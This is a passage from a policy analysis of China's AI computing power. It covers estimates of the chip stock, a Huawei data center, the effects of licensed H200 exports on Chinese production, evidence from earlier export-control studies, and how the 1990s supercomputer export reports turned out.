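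The Chinese stock could be larger, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, and the computing power would be greater if many were newer models. But some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, or been imported legally before Washington restricted them.

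The Chinese government reports a national total of more than 1,800 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). If officials counted 16-bit operations, that is about 1.8 million H100s, almost exactly ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in the country. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* compares the official total with about 300 exaflops for all the supercomputers on the Top500 list, and concludes that Western analysts have missed much of China's capacity. The comparison is misleading because the Top500 ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do far more slowly than arithmetic in the short number formats used for AI.

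China's share of the global stock is probably falling. If it adds 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own chips in 2026 and smugglers bring in another 300,000, it would have about 3.2 million out of a world total of 55 to 65 million, or 5 to 6 per cent. Epoch AI's customs data do not yet show such a steep fall, and this estimate depends on how many chips Google, Amazon and AMD actually produce.

### Location and control

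Chinese firms also use chips located in other countries. Including these raises ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models and their users also got about 2.8 million. It is reassuring that the two did not compare their work until they had finished, but with ranges this wide, some of the agreement must be luck.

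American companies also control chips in data centres in many other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of that capacity may serve Chinese customers. If so, counting chips by user instead of by owner would move those chips from the American total to the Chinese one.

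| What is counted | China | Compared with | China's figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026, by number | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 25% |
| The same chips, by arithmetic | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | 3.8% |
| The same chips, by memory bandwidth | 1.15 million | About 21 million | 5–6% |
| All designers' output in 2026, by arithmetic | 1.1 million | 34–44 million (American designers) | 2.5–3.3% |
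| Stock at the end of 2025, Chinese-designed | 0.9 million | 20 million (world) | 4.5% |
| Stock at the end of 2025, located in China | 1.8 million | 20 million (world) | 9% |
| Stock at the end of 2025, usable by Chinese firms | 2.8 million | 20 million (world) | 14% |

The rows on Chinese-designed chips are the right ones for forecasting what China could do if cut off. The last row is the best guide to what Chinese developers can do now, though the limits on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in November 2026 may reduce that capacity.

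### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals also don't show how many chips a country can use in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images and estimated the computers' electrical capacity from how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, and three of those seemed to be running. In one image, coloured "ghosts" around the fans showed that they were turning.

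To work out how many chips the buildings hold, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a chip takes four months to go from sale to use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

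Comparing Horinger with earlier American data centres is perhaps more useful. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached about that size two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The leading American site passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so Horinger would by then be about three years behind.

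Cottier and Bye think two other sites in China may match or slightly exceed this one. Chinese companies could also train models across several sites or rent a bigger cluster abroad. The estimate of the chips inside this site is based on sales figures, not direct observation of the servers.

### What licensed H200 sales would add

BIS's January 2026 rule capped exports of each chip to China at half its US sales. In March, Khawam estimated the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, "roughly twice" what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at up to a million. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the cap is about equal to Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone, not twice as much.

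"Roughly twice" implies a Chinese output of about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the difference may be due to when the estimate was made. Forecasters in 2025 expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026, and did not foresee that half its output would use slower memory. A forecast of 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, for example, would give 456,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison also depends on whether Chinese production includes chips that contain foreign memory. Without them, Huawei's 2026 output falls from 880,000 to about 500,000, and the cap is 1.8 times that. Khawam's comparison is therefore about right for chips with Chinese memory, but too high for Huawei's total output.

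| Baseline | H100-equivalents | Increase from 900,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory only | 500,000 | 180% |
| Huawei's whole 2026 output | 880,000 | 102% |
| All Chinese designers' 2026 output | 1.1 million | 82% |
| Stock in China at the end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 50% |
| Everything Chinese firms could use at the end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 32% |

American designers' output for 2026 is 30 to 40 times that of Chinese designers. Counting the full cap of 900,000 H200s as Chinese supply instead of American would cut the ratio to between 16 and 22, which is still far from parity. Supporters of sales can fairly say the chips are a small part of American output, and opponents can fairly reply that they would nearly double China's new supply. The second comparison is more informative for a licence decision because it describes what the buyer gains.

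The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that buying three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would more than double the computing power already in the country.

Deliveries have been far below the cap. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November. That adds about 2 per cent to the stock there.

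*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If they all crossed the border, the mainland stock would grow by a third. But the true number is probably much lower, unless intermediaries bought most of the chips elsewhere or Nvidia had not yet recorded the sales. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $18 billion, whereas Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in its best recent quarter. Officials could settle the number with shipping records, and should do so before estimating how much another licence would add.

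### Why Chinese models trail by only months

China has much less computing power than the United States, but its models are not far behind, so computing power does not determine everything. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a wider gap in cybersecurity. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay in the Hoover Institution's magazine *Freedom Frequency*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much computing power.

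The seven-to-one gap in computing power can be converted into months to compare it with the six-month gap in models. If American computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the United States had a seventh of its present capacity about 20 months ago. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, that was about 25 months ago. China is therefore about two years behind in computing power and three to nine months behind in models. The difference between the two lags still needs explaining, but it is smaller than the seven-to-one ratio makes it appear.

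Raschka's comparison also reflects more than differences between countries. The same method put the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon has far more chips than any Chinese company, so things besides chips clearly matter.

**Efficiency.** Chinese developers have strong reasons to get more from each chip. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports growing use of open models that need less computing power. Efficiency explains how Chinese companies make good models with few chips. It does not explain why richer American laboratories are not further ahead, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and the American laboratories can apply them to more chips.

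**Learning from American models.** The two House committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which is training on another model's answers. Distillation would also explain why Chinese developers stay close behind without overtaking, since they can only copy what American companies have released. No public evidence shows how many months it saves them. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to restrict smuggled chips, rented chips and training on American models' outputs all at once, as Michael Parekh describes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. These restrictions may provide a test. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, these channels mattered, though it would be hard to tell which one mattered most.

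Chinese companies can also train on foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of what they can use; Grunewald puts it at almost half. Moonshot AI, which makes the best-known Chinese model, Kimi, may be one of the companies using them. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

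The total also matters less for training than it seems. A run on 50,000 H100s would use less than 2 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese firms. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips can therefore still train a few very large models if one company can gather enough of them. Some Chinese companies may now be able to do this with domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's failure with R2 is already a poor guide to what Huawei's customers can do.

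Chip sales affect released models only after a delay. Chips enter use four months after sale, and training and testing take several more months, so a model released in December 2026 probably depends mostly on chips sold in 2025 or early 2026. Most of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make this year have yet to affect any released model. Some Chinese researchers expect the gap to grow. Khawam cites Alibaba's top AI scientist, who gave China at most a 20 per cent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years and named computing power as the main constraint. But advocates of export controls could cite this delay every year, so the explanation is credible only if the gap in models widens during 2027.

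**Unreleased American models.** Raschka compared models that the public can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If those were six months ahead of the released versions, the American lead would be about nine months instead of three. Nobody outside the companies can measure how far ahead the unreleased models are, and Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too. Policymakers could ask the American companies.

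A shortage of chips limits how many copies of an AI model a country can run, which benchmarks usually don't measure because they test one copy at a time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it increasingly becomes an advantage in labour, with more AI researchers running more experiments and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. The evidence so far is indirect. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is consistent with Chinese models doing much less work, but the revenue gap may also reflect Chinese companies charging less and giving more away.

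The foreign-chip explanation has the most direct evidence, and learning from American models probably accounts for much of the rest. But the number of agents Chinese companies can run matters most in assessing a large H200 licence. Chinese developers can already gather enough chips to train a competitive model, so another 900,000 chips might not narrow the gap in benchmark scores by much. They would let Chinese companies run about a third more copies of whatever models they have, or slightly fewer where memory bandwidth is the limit, because the H20s already in China supply so much bandwidth. Benchmark scores would not reflect that gain, even though the number of copies can matter as much as the quality of each one in cyber operations.

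## Whether selling American chips would slow Chinese production

Supporters of H200 sales accept that the chips would give China more computing power now, but they expect the sales to lead China to make fewer chips of its own and depend more on American ones. The determination called for in the AI OVERWATCH Act is largely a judgement on whether this expectation is correct.

### The case for sales

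When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China in July 2025, David Sacks said the sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to win a bigger share of the global market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He defended H200 sales on similar grounds that December, saying that by selling "lagging" chips "you can take market share away from Huawei" (Bloomberg, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The H200 was supposed to be good enough to beat Huawei's chips but about 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

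Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued more broadly in an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if Nvidia gave up China, Chinese chipmakers would gain the scale to build their own software and a loyal base of programmers. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so developers in other countries would then want the chips that run those models best.

The full argument has five steps:

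1. China's drive to make its own chips depends on whether it can import better ones.
2. Imported chips take the place of Chinese ones.
3. Without those sales, Huawei has less money to invest, less experience and fewer programmers working with its chips.
4. Chinese companies' dependence on American chips and software gives Washington leverage.
5. These gains outweigh the computing power that China receives.

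Much depends on whether imports replace Chinese chips. If they don't, Huawei loses no sales and keeps its money and its customers.

### Beijing's limits on imports

China started funding a domestic chip industry long before US controls made it hard to buy American chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* lists a $47.5 billion state fund from May 2024 as the third round of state investment in a decade. The first came in 2014, when Chinese companies could buy almost any American chip. The 2024 round was the largest, so US controls may have increased the investment.

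Beijing has also turned down American chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy them, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks they more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and to press for better chips. When Washington offered the H200 that December, Beijing held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. It later approved some purchases, reportedly on the condition that buyers also buy Chinese chips.

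Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks said of China, "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought Beijing had worked out the American strategy and wanted to support Huawei.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July 2026. Officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while Beijing kept its goal of self-sufficiency.

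This looks like a quota designed to fill gaps in Chinese production. Beijing let in chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. If Beijing keeps managing imports this way, they will displace few Chinese chips, however many licences Washington grants. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but Beijing still decided how many chips entered the country.

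Sacks's supporters can reasonably reply that Beijing would not need to protect Huawei from Nvidia unless it expected Huawei to lose sales. Unrestricted imports might well hurt Huawei, but Washington has no obvious way to make Beijing allow them.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the refusals are "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies are so short of computing power. If so, Beijing might accept far more chips on better terms, but that would not mean it had given up on making its own. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". His statement is weak evidence by itself, since an industry official would probably say this anyway. The purchase conditions are better evidence, because they make Chinese companies buy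 chips they might not otherwise choose.

### Whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one

Suppose a Chinese company wants 200,000 chips and Huawei can supply 100,000. If the company gets 100,000 H200s, it will still buy everything Huawei can offer. Imports start to replace Chinese chips only when the combined supply exceeds demand.

China does not seem close to that point. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its customers want, and it and three other Chinese designers raised their prices in September 2026. If Huawei were losing customers to the H200, it should be cutting prices. American chips are also scarce in China. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. For now, nearly every H200 that reaches China probably adds to the country's computing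 power.

In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this objection to Huang, who seemed to be claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang replied that buyers who can't get the better product take the only one available. That makes sense if Huawei has chips left to sell. Huang believes it does. He said that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that China had plenty of logic dies and memory. The production estimates don't support him. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. If Huang were right, selling American chips would displace more Chinese chips, but refusing to sell them would also hurt China less.

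Even during a shortage, imports could hurt Huawei by lowering prices. The price of its Ascend 950PR rose by about 20,000 yuan during 2026. If imports had prevented that increase, Huawei would have earned about 15 billion yuan less on the 750,000 chips it planned to ship, or $2.1 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. That is a sixth of the AI chip revenue it expected for the year, a serious loss for Huawei but one Beijing could afford to cover.

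Weaker Nvidia products might compete with Huawei more directly than the H200 does. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. The cards' combined list price is over $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue. If Beijing lets the cards in, the companies will probably use many of them for inference work that Beijing wants to keep for Chinese chips.

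Displacement becomes more plausible later in the decade. New Chinese factory capacity should arrive in the second half of 2027, and Huawei's training chips should improve. If supply catches up with demand, customers who can buy Nvidia chips may leave Chinese ones unsold. Investors deciding in 2027 whether to pay for a factory that opens in 2029 would have to consider that risk. Private investors might hold back, but state funds are less likely to, since they exist partly to build factories that the market wouldn't.

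### Huawei's growth without Nvidia

Huawei's AI chip business has grown quickly while Nvidia has been losing market share in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei made $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had gone from 95 per cent of the Chinese market to zero, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years. They attributed this to US restrictions and to Chinese pressure on buyers to meet up to 80 per cent of demand from domestic suppliers.

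Huawei expected its revenue to grow by about 60 per cent, which fits the claim that the controls helped it, but the controls can't explain all of that growth. TrendForce had forecast that China's whole market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60 per cent in the same year, so Huawei could have grown about as fast just by keeping its share. Some of the growth also came from higher prices.

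More revenue does not quickly increase chip production, because memory and new machines are scarce. Factory workers learn by making chips, but SMIC's advanced lines are already full, so more orders for Huawei's chips give them no extra practice.

Of all the benefits Huawei gets from Nvidia's absence, improvements to its software are probably the hardest for Washington to reverse. When Alibaba's engineers have to use Huawei chips, they find bugs, rewrite programs and train colleagues, which makes the next Huawei chip easier to use. Huawei's programming software, CANN, reportedly has more than four million developers, though Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, has many more.

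### Studies of earlier export controls

Some critics argue that export controls speed up China's self-reliance, which they are meant to prevent. The think tank CEPA, for example, concludes that US pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. The best evidence for this claim comes from a much older rule.

In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of goods that could help the Chinese military. It had dropped 18 of the 77 product categories on its draft list after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the second group's change from the first's. The second group's change stands for what would have happened to the first without the rule.

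The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from the whole world, so other countries did not replace the lost supply. The firms then spent 49.1 per cent more on research and development and filed 41.3 per cent more patent applications. The increase was concentrated among firms not owned by the state.

The results for Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods are more relevant here because Huawei is in a similar position, selling to companies that can no longer buy freely from Nvidia. Those suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but from a low starting point. The chance that a supplier filed any such application in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

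BIS decided which products to drop from the list by considering how useful each was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could get it elsewhere. Chinese firms may have had other reasons to work on the products that stayed on the list, such as rising military demand. Patents also measure inventive effort better than they measure production. A supplier in 2007 may have been able to turn its inventions into goods, but US controls on chip-making machines are meant to stop Huawei and SMIC from doing so.

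*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms before and after BIS put them on the Entity List, its export blacklist, with firms it had not listed. All three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency. The data do not show whether a firm moved business to a new, unlisted company, so part of the decline may be business that continued under another name.

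Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms spent more on research or filed more patents. Those findings need not contradict their own results, because a shrinking firm can still put more effort into replacing what it has lost. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year, partly through government subsidies, but had little effect, or even a negative one, on innovation output. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. A firm that lost 58 per cent of its revenue and spent the same on research would more than double its intensity.

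Another result gives Sacks some support. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents abroad because losing sales in the United States gave them less reason to innovate. If Huawei lost sales to Nvidia, it might also have less reason to innovate.

None of these researchers measured how a ban on a finished product affects output when the domestic producer also has trouble getting machines, which is the most important question for the strategy. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a protected market, but controls on machines and memory limit how much it can make. On this evidence, the ban probably leads to more Chinese research over several years, but the evidence is little help in estimating Chinese output in 2027.

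### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

The argument about leverage depends on how hard it is for Chinese developers to switch away from Nvidia. In his interview with Huang, Dwarkesh Patel said that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. Patel added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from taking over. Huang answered that changing chips is much harder than changing cars. He compared Nvidia to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that are hard to replace because switching takes so much time and money.

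In the same interview, Huang said that if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". That month, DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch and that DeepSeek gave neither Nvidia nor AMD the same early access. DeepSeek serves the model from Huawei chips. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered V4 within hours, and the demand helped push up the price of the 950PR.

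DeepSeek moved away from Nvidia's chips after using them for years, which weakens the idea that American sales create lasting dependence. But V4 also weakens Huang's warning about a world tied to Chinese chips. DeepSeek published the model's weights in standard formats that work with CUDA-based software, so developers elsewhere can run it on Nvidia hardware.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than inference. DeepSeek earlier failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and Chinese companies still want the H200 for training because of Nvidia's software. Any leverage Washington has is therefore mostly over the next generation of Chinese models. Meituan says it has trained a very large model on Chinese chips, and if that is true, this leverage is shrinking too.

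Dependence on Nvidia has lasted even with few licensed sales. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company filings and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan, about $3.2 billion, built around restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. The total overstates spending on chips because it includes unfinished projects, buildings and power systems. It still suggests that many smaller Chinese organisations prefer Nvidia even when its chips are expensive and hard to get, and that Washington does not need to license H200s to keep them dependent.

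Leverage is also difficult to use, because the chips already in China keep working after the United States stops selling. Every cut-off gives Beijing another reason to avoid depending on American suppliers. Chinese buyers learned from the brief H20 ban of 2025 that their supply could end with little warning. Dmitri Alperovitch, a critic of H200 sales, went further than this evidence does when he called Nvidia's argument "knowingly false" on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*.

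### Computing power now, less production later

Sales would leave China with less computing power in the end only if they reduced later Chinese production by more than the number of chips sold. The table shows how large the reduction would have to be. It assumes that Chinese designers make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that the United States sells 900,000 H200s a year, about the most that the January 2026 rule would allow. The growth rates are illustrative.

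| Yearly growth in Chinese output | Output in 2027–2029 without US sales | Cut needed to offset one year of sales | Cut needed to offset three years of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 million | 27% | 82% |
| 25% | 5.2 million | 17% | 52% |
| 100% | 15.4 million | 6% | 18% |

Lower Chinese production could offset one year of sales if that production is about to grow very fast and the sales slow it even slightly. If production grows slowly, as the memory shortage suggests it might, the cut would have to be implausibly large. The table also understates the cut needed. SMIC already has or has ordered most of the machines it will use in 2027, so nearly all of the cut would have to come in 2028 and 2029. With 25 per cent growth, Chinese output in those two years would have to fall by 23 per cent to offset one year of sales. In addition, an H200 that arrives in early 2027 does three years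 of work by the end of 2029, while a chip that Huawei fails to make in 2029 would have done less than one year of work by then.

Dwarkesh Patel argued that the next few years are critical because AI models are becoming capable of serious cyberattacks, and American companies need time to fix their software before China has such models and enough chips to run many copies. Huang answered that China already has all the computing power it needs for this. China probably does have enough to train a dangerous model, but more chips would still let it run more copies. If the danger is greatest before 2029, a reduction in Chinese chip production after that would matter little. In a rivalry lasting decades, it could be reasonable to accept a larger Chinese stock of chips now in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry later, if there were good evidence that sales would weaken it.

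Supporters of sales also argue that they benefit American companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group, points out that leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad and use it to pay for research. But Nvidia's research budget for 2025, which he puts at over $12 billion, is about a ninth of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of that revenue, so Nvidia can pay for its research without them. Chips for China also compete with American orders for limited manufacturing capacity, so part of the revenue from China would replace sales at home.

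The concern is more serious for American chipmakers as a group. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors minimal controls, models a complete end to US chip sales to China. In its model, American companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, less than half of what South Korean companies gain. The model covers every kind of chip, and no South Korean company could replace Nvidia's AI chips today. Still, the results give little reason to think that Chinese chipmakers would quickly gain most of the sales American ones lost.

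### What would decide the question

The graphics card order offers the best near-term test. If three million Nvidia cards reach Chinese companies and Huawei still sells everything it makes at the same prices, the imports are adding to Chinese computing power. If Huawei cuts prices, builds up unsold stock or orders fewer wafers from SMIC, the imports are displacing Chinese chips. The 950PR's price would eventually fall anyway as the chip ages, so analysts would have to allow for that.

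Beijing's import quotas will show what it wants American chips for. Huawei's 950DT training chip should become available in larger numbers in 2027. If Beijing then approves fewer H200s, it is using imports to cover a temporary shortage. If it approves more even though Huawei has training chips to sell, Sacks's view of Chinese policy becomes more credible.

Orders for chip-making machines would give the earliest sign of an effect on production, well over a year before output changed. American officials could compare orders by SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, and payouts by state funds, before and after each change in US policy. If orders fell when imports became easier, that would mean Beijing's effort does depend on access to American chips. Officials can already make this comparison for the H20 and H200 decisions of 2025. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 is a weaker test, because few H200s had reached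 the mainland and Colette Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The best test of lock-in would be whether a leading Chinese developer that could get enough H200s still chose to train its main model on Huawei chips. One company doing this under government pressure would be weak evidence against lock-in. If several did so by choice, more H200 sales would be unlikely to keep Chinese AI on American hardware.

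## How earlier official assessments turned out

Congress has asked for assessments like this one before. In 1997 it required the president to report on foreign supply and military uses before relaxing export controls on supercomputers. More recently, Commerce Department officials told Congress how many advanced chips they thought China could make. Later evidence shows that officials tended to exaggerate how easily China could get supercomputers elsewhere, and that the Commerce Department's 2025 figure for Huawei's chips was probably far too low.

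### The supercomputer reports

In the 1990s the US government measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as it now measures AI chips by TPP. In January 1996 the Clinton administration began letting exporters sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

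In 1998, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reports on high-performance computers, both with the main title *Export Controls*. One found that officials had relied on a Stanford University study with little evidence for its main conclusion, that these computers were too widespread to control. The other concluded that countries of national security concern could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) from foreign suppliers.

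By then Congress had already acted. Section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, required a report from the president before any new limit took effect. The statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, sets three minimum requirements:

- address how far computers between the old and new limits are available from other countries;
- address all potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level;
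- assess how those uses would affect US national security.

The report had to be unclassified, with a classified supplement if necessary. Under the version amended in 2000, the new limit took effect 60 days after the president submitted the report and did not need Congress's approval. GAO reviewed the results, and the table shows its findings on three of the increases.

| Announced | Limit for China, in MTOPS | Foreign availability | Military uses | Effect on national security |
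|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 7,000 to 12,300, for civilian buyers | Addressed, but overstated | Addressed | Not assessed |
| January 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Addressed | Selected examples only | Not assessed |
| January 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 | Prediction proved wrong | Little analysis | Not assessed |

In the 1999 report, officials discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry instead of providing the national security assessment. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the Commerce and Defense Departments replied that the most serious security issue was the US military's reliance on that industry. This was a legitimate concern, but Congress had asked what other countries could do with the computers. Officials writing the AI chip strategy could do the same by discussing Nvidia's market share instead of China's military.

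The 1999 report also described computers below the new limit as "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". GAO could not test this claim because officials had not defined either term. The officials had also cited German and Japanese manufacturers as alternative suppliers, although both countries had their own export controls.

When officials wrote the president's report in 2001, they left out a figure that would have made it harder to defend raising the export limit on computers. Westin (2001), a GAO managing director, told the Senate in *Export Controls* that computers below the new limit could run all but four of 194 militarily significant applications. The list of applications came from a study that the Defense and Commerce Departments had sponsored and that officials had used for the report.

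In the report behind the 2002 increase, officials predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and they named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit and had told Defense officials that these servers would flood the market. Commerce did not formally study foreign suppliers. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

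### Whether the reports constrained decisions

The reports had little visible effect on policy. In just over four years after the law passed, the limit for civilian buyers in China rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of 27. However, the law's waiting period delayed the full effect of increases announced in August 2000 until the next fiscal year, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. The requirement may also have discouraged proposals that never became public, but there is no evidence of this.

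Another part of section 1211 seems to have stopped more sales. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping computers above a set performance level, and other agencies could object within ten days. Westin reported that exporters sent 3,764 complete notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Commerce asked for licence applications in 204 of these cases and did not grant a licence in 165. It formally denied 12 and returned the other 153, some because of concerns about the buyer and some because information was missing.

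The decisions to raise the limit were easier to defend than the reports justifying them. By October 1999 a single AMD processor already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so an unchanged limit would soon have covered ordinary office computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) itself called the control system ineffective, because a buyer could link many weaker machines into a powerful one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinated export controls, raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002. The administration may therefore have chosen a reasonable limit and justified it badly. Congress had required the reports so that it could judge such choices, but they did not contain what it needed to do so.

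### China's chip factories

GAO's *Export Controls* (April 2002) found similar gaps in the government's knowledge of Chinese chipmaking. It estimated that China's semiconductor industry had been seven to ten years behind the United States in 1986 and was at most two years behind by 2002. Officials told GAO that they used export controls to keep China at least two generations behind, or about three to four years. When GAO published this, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that keeping China two generations behind was policy.

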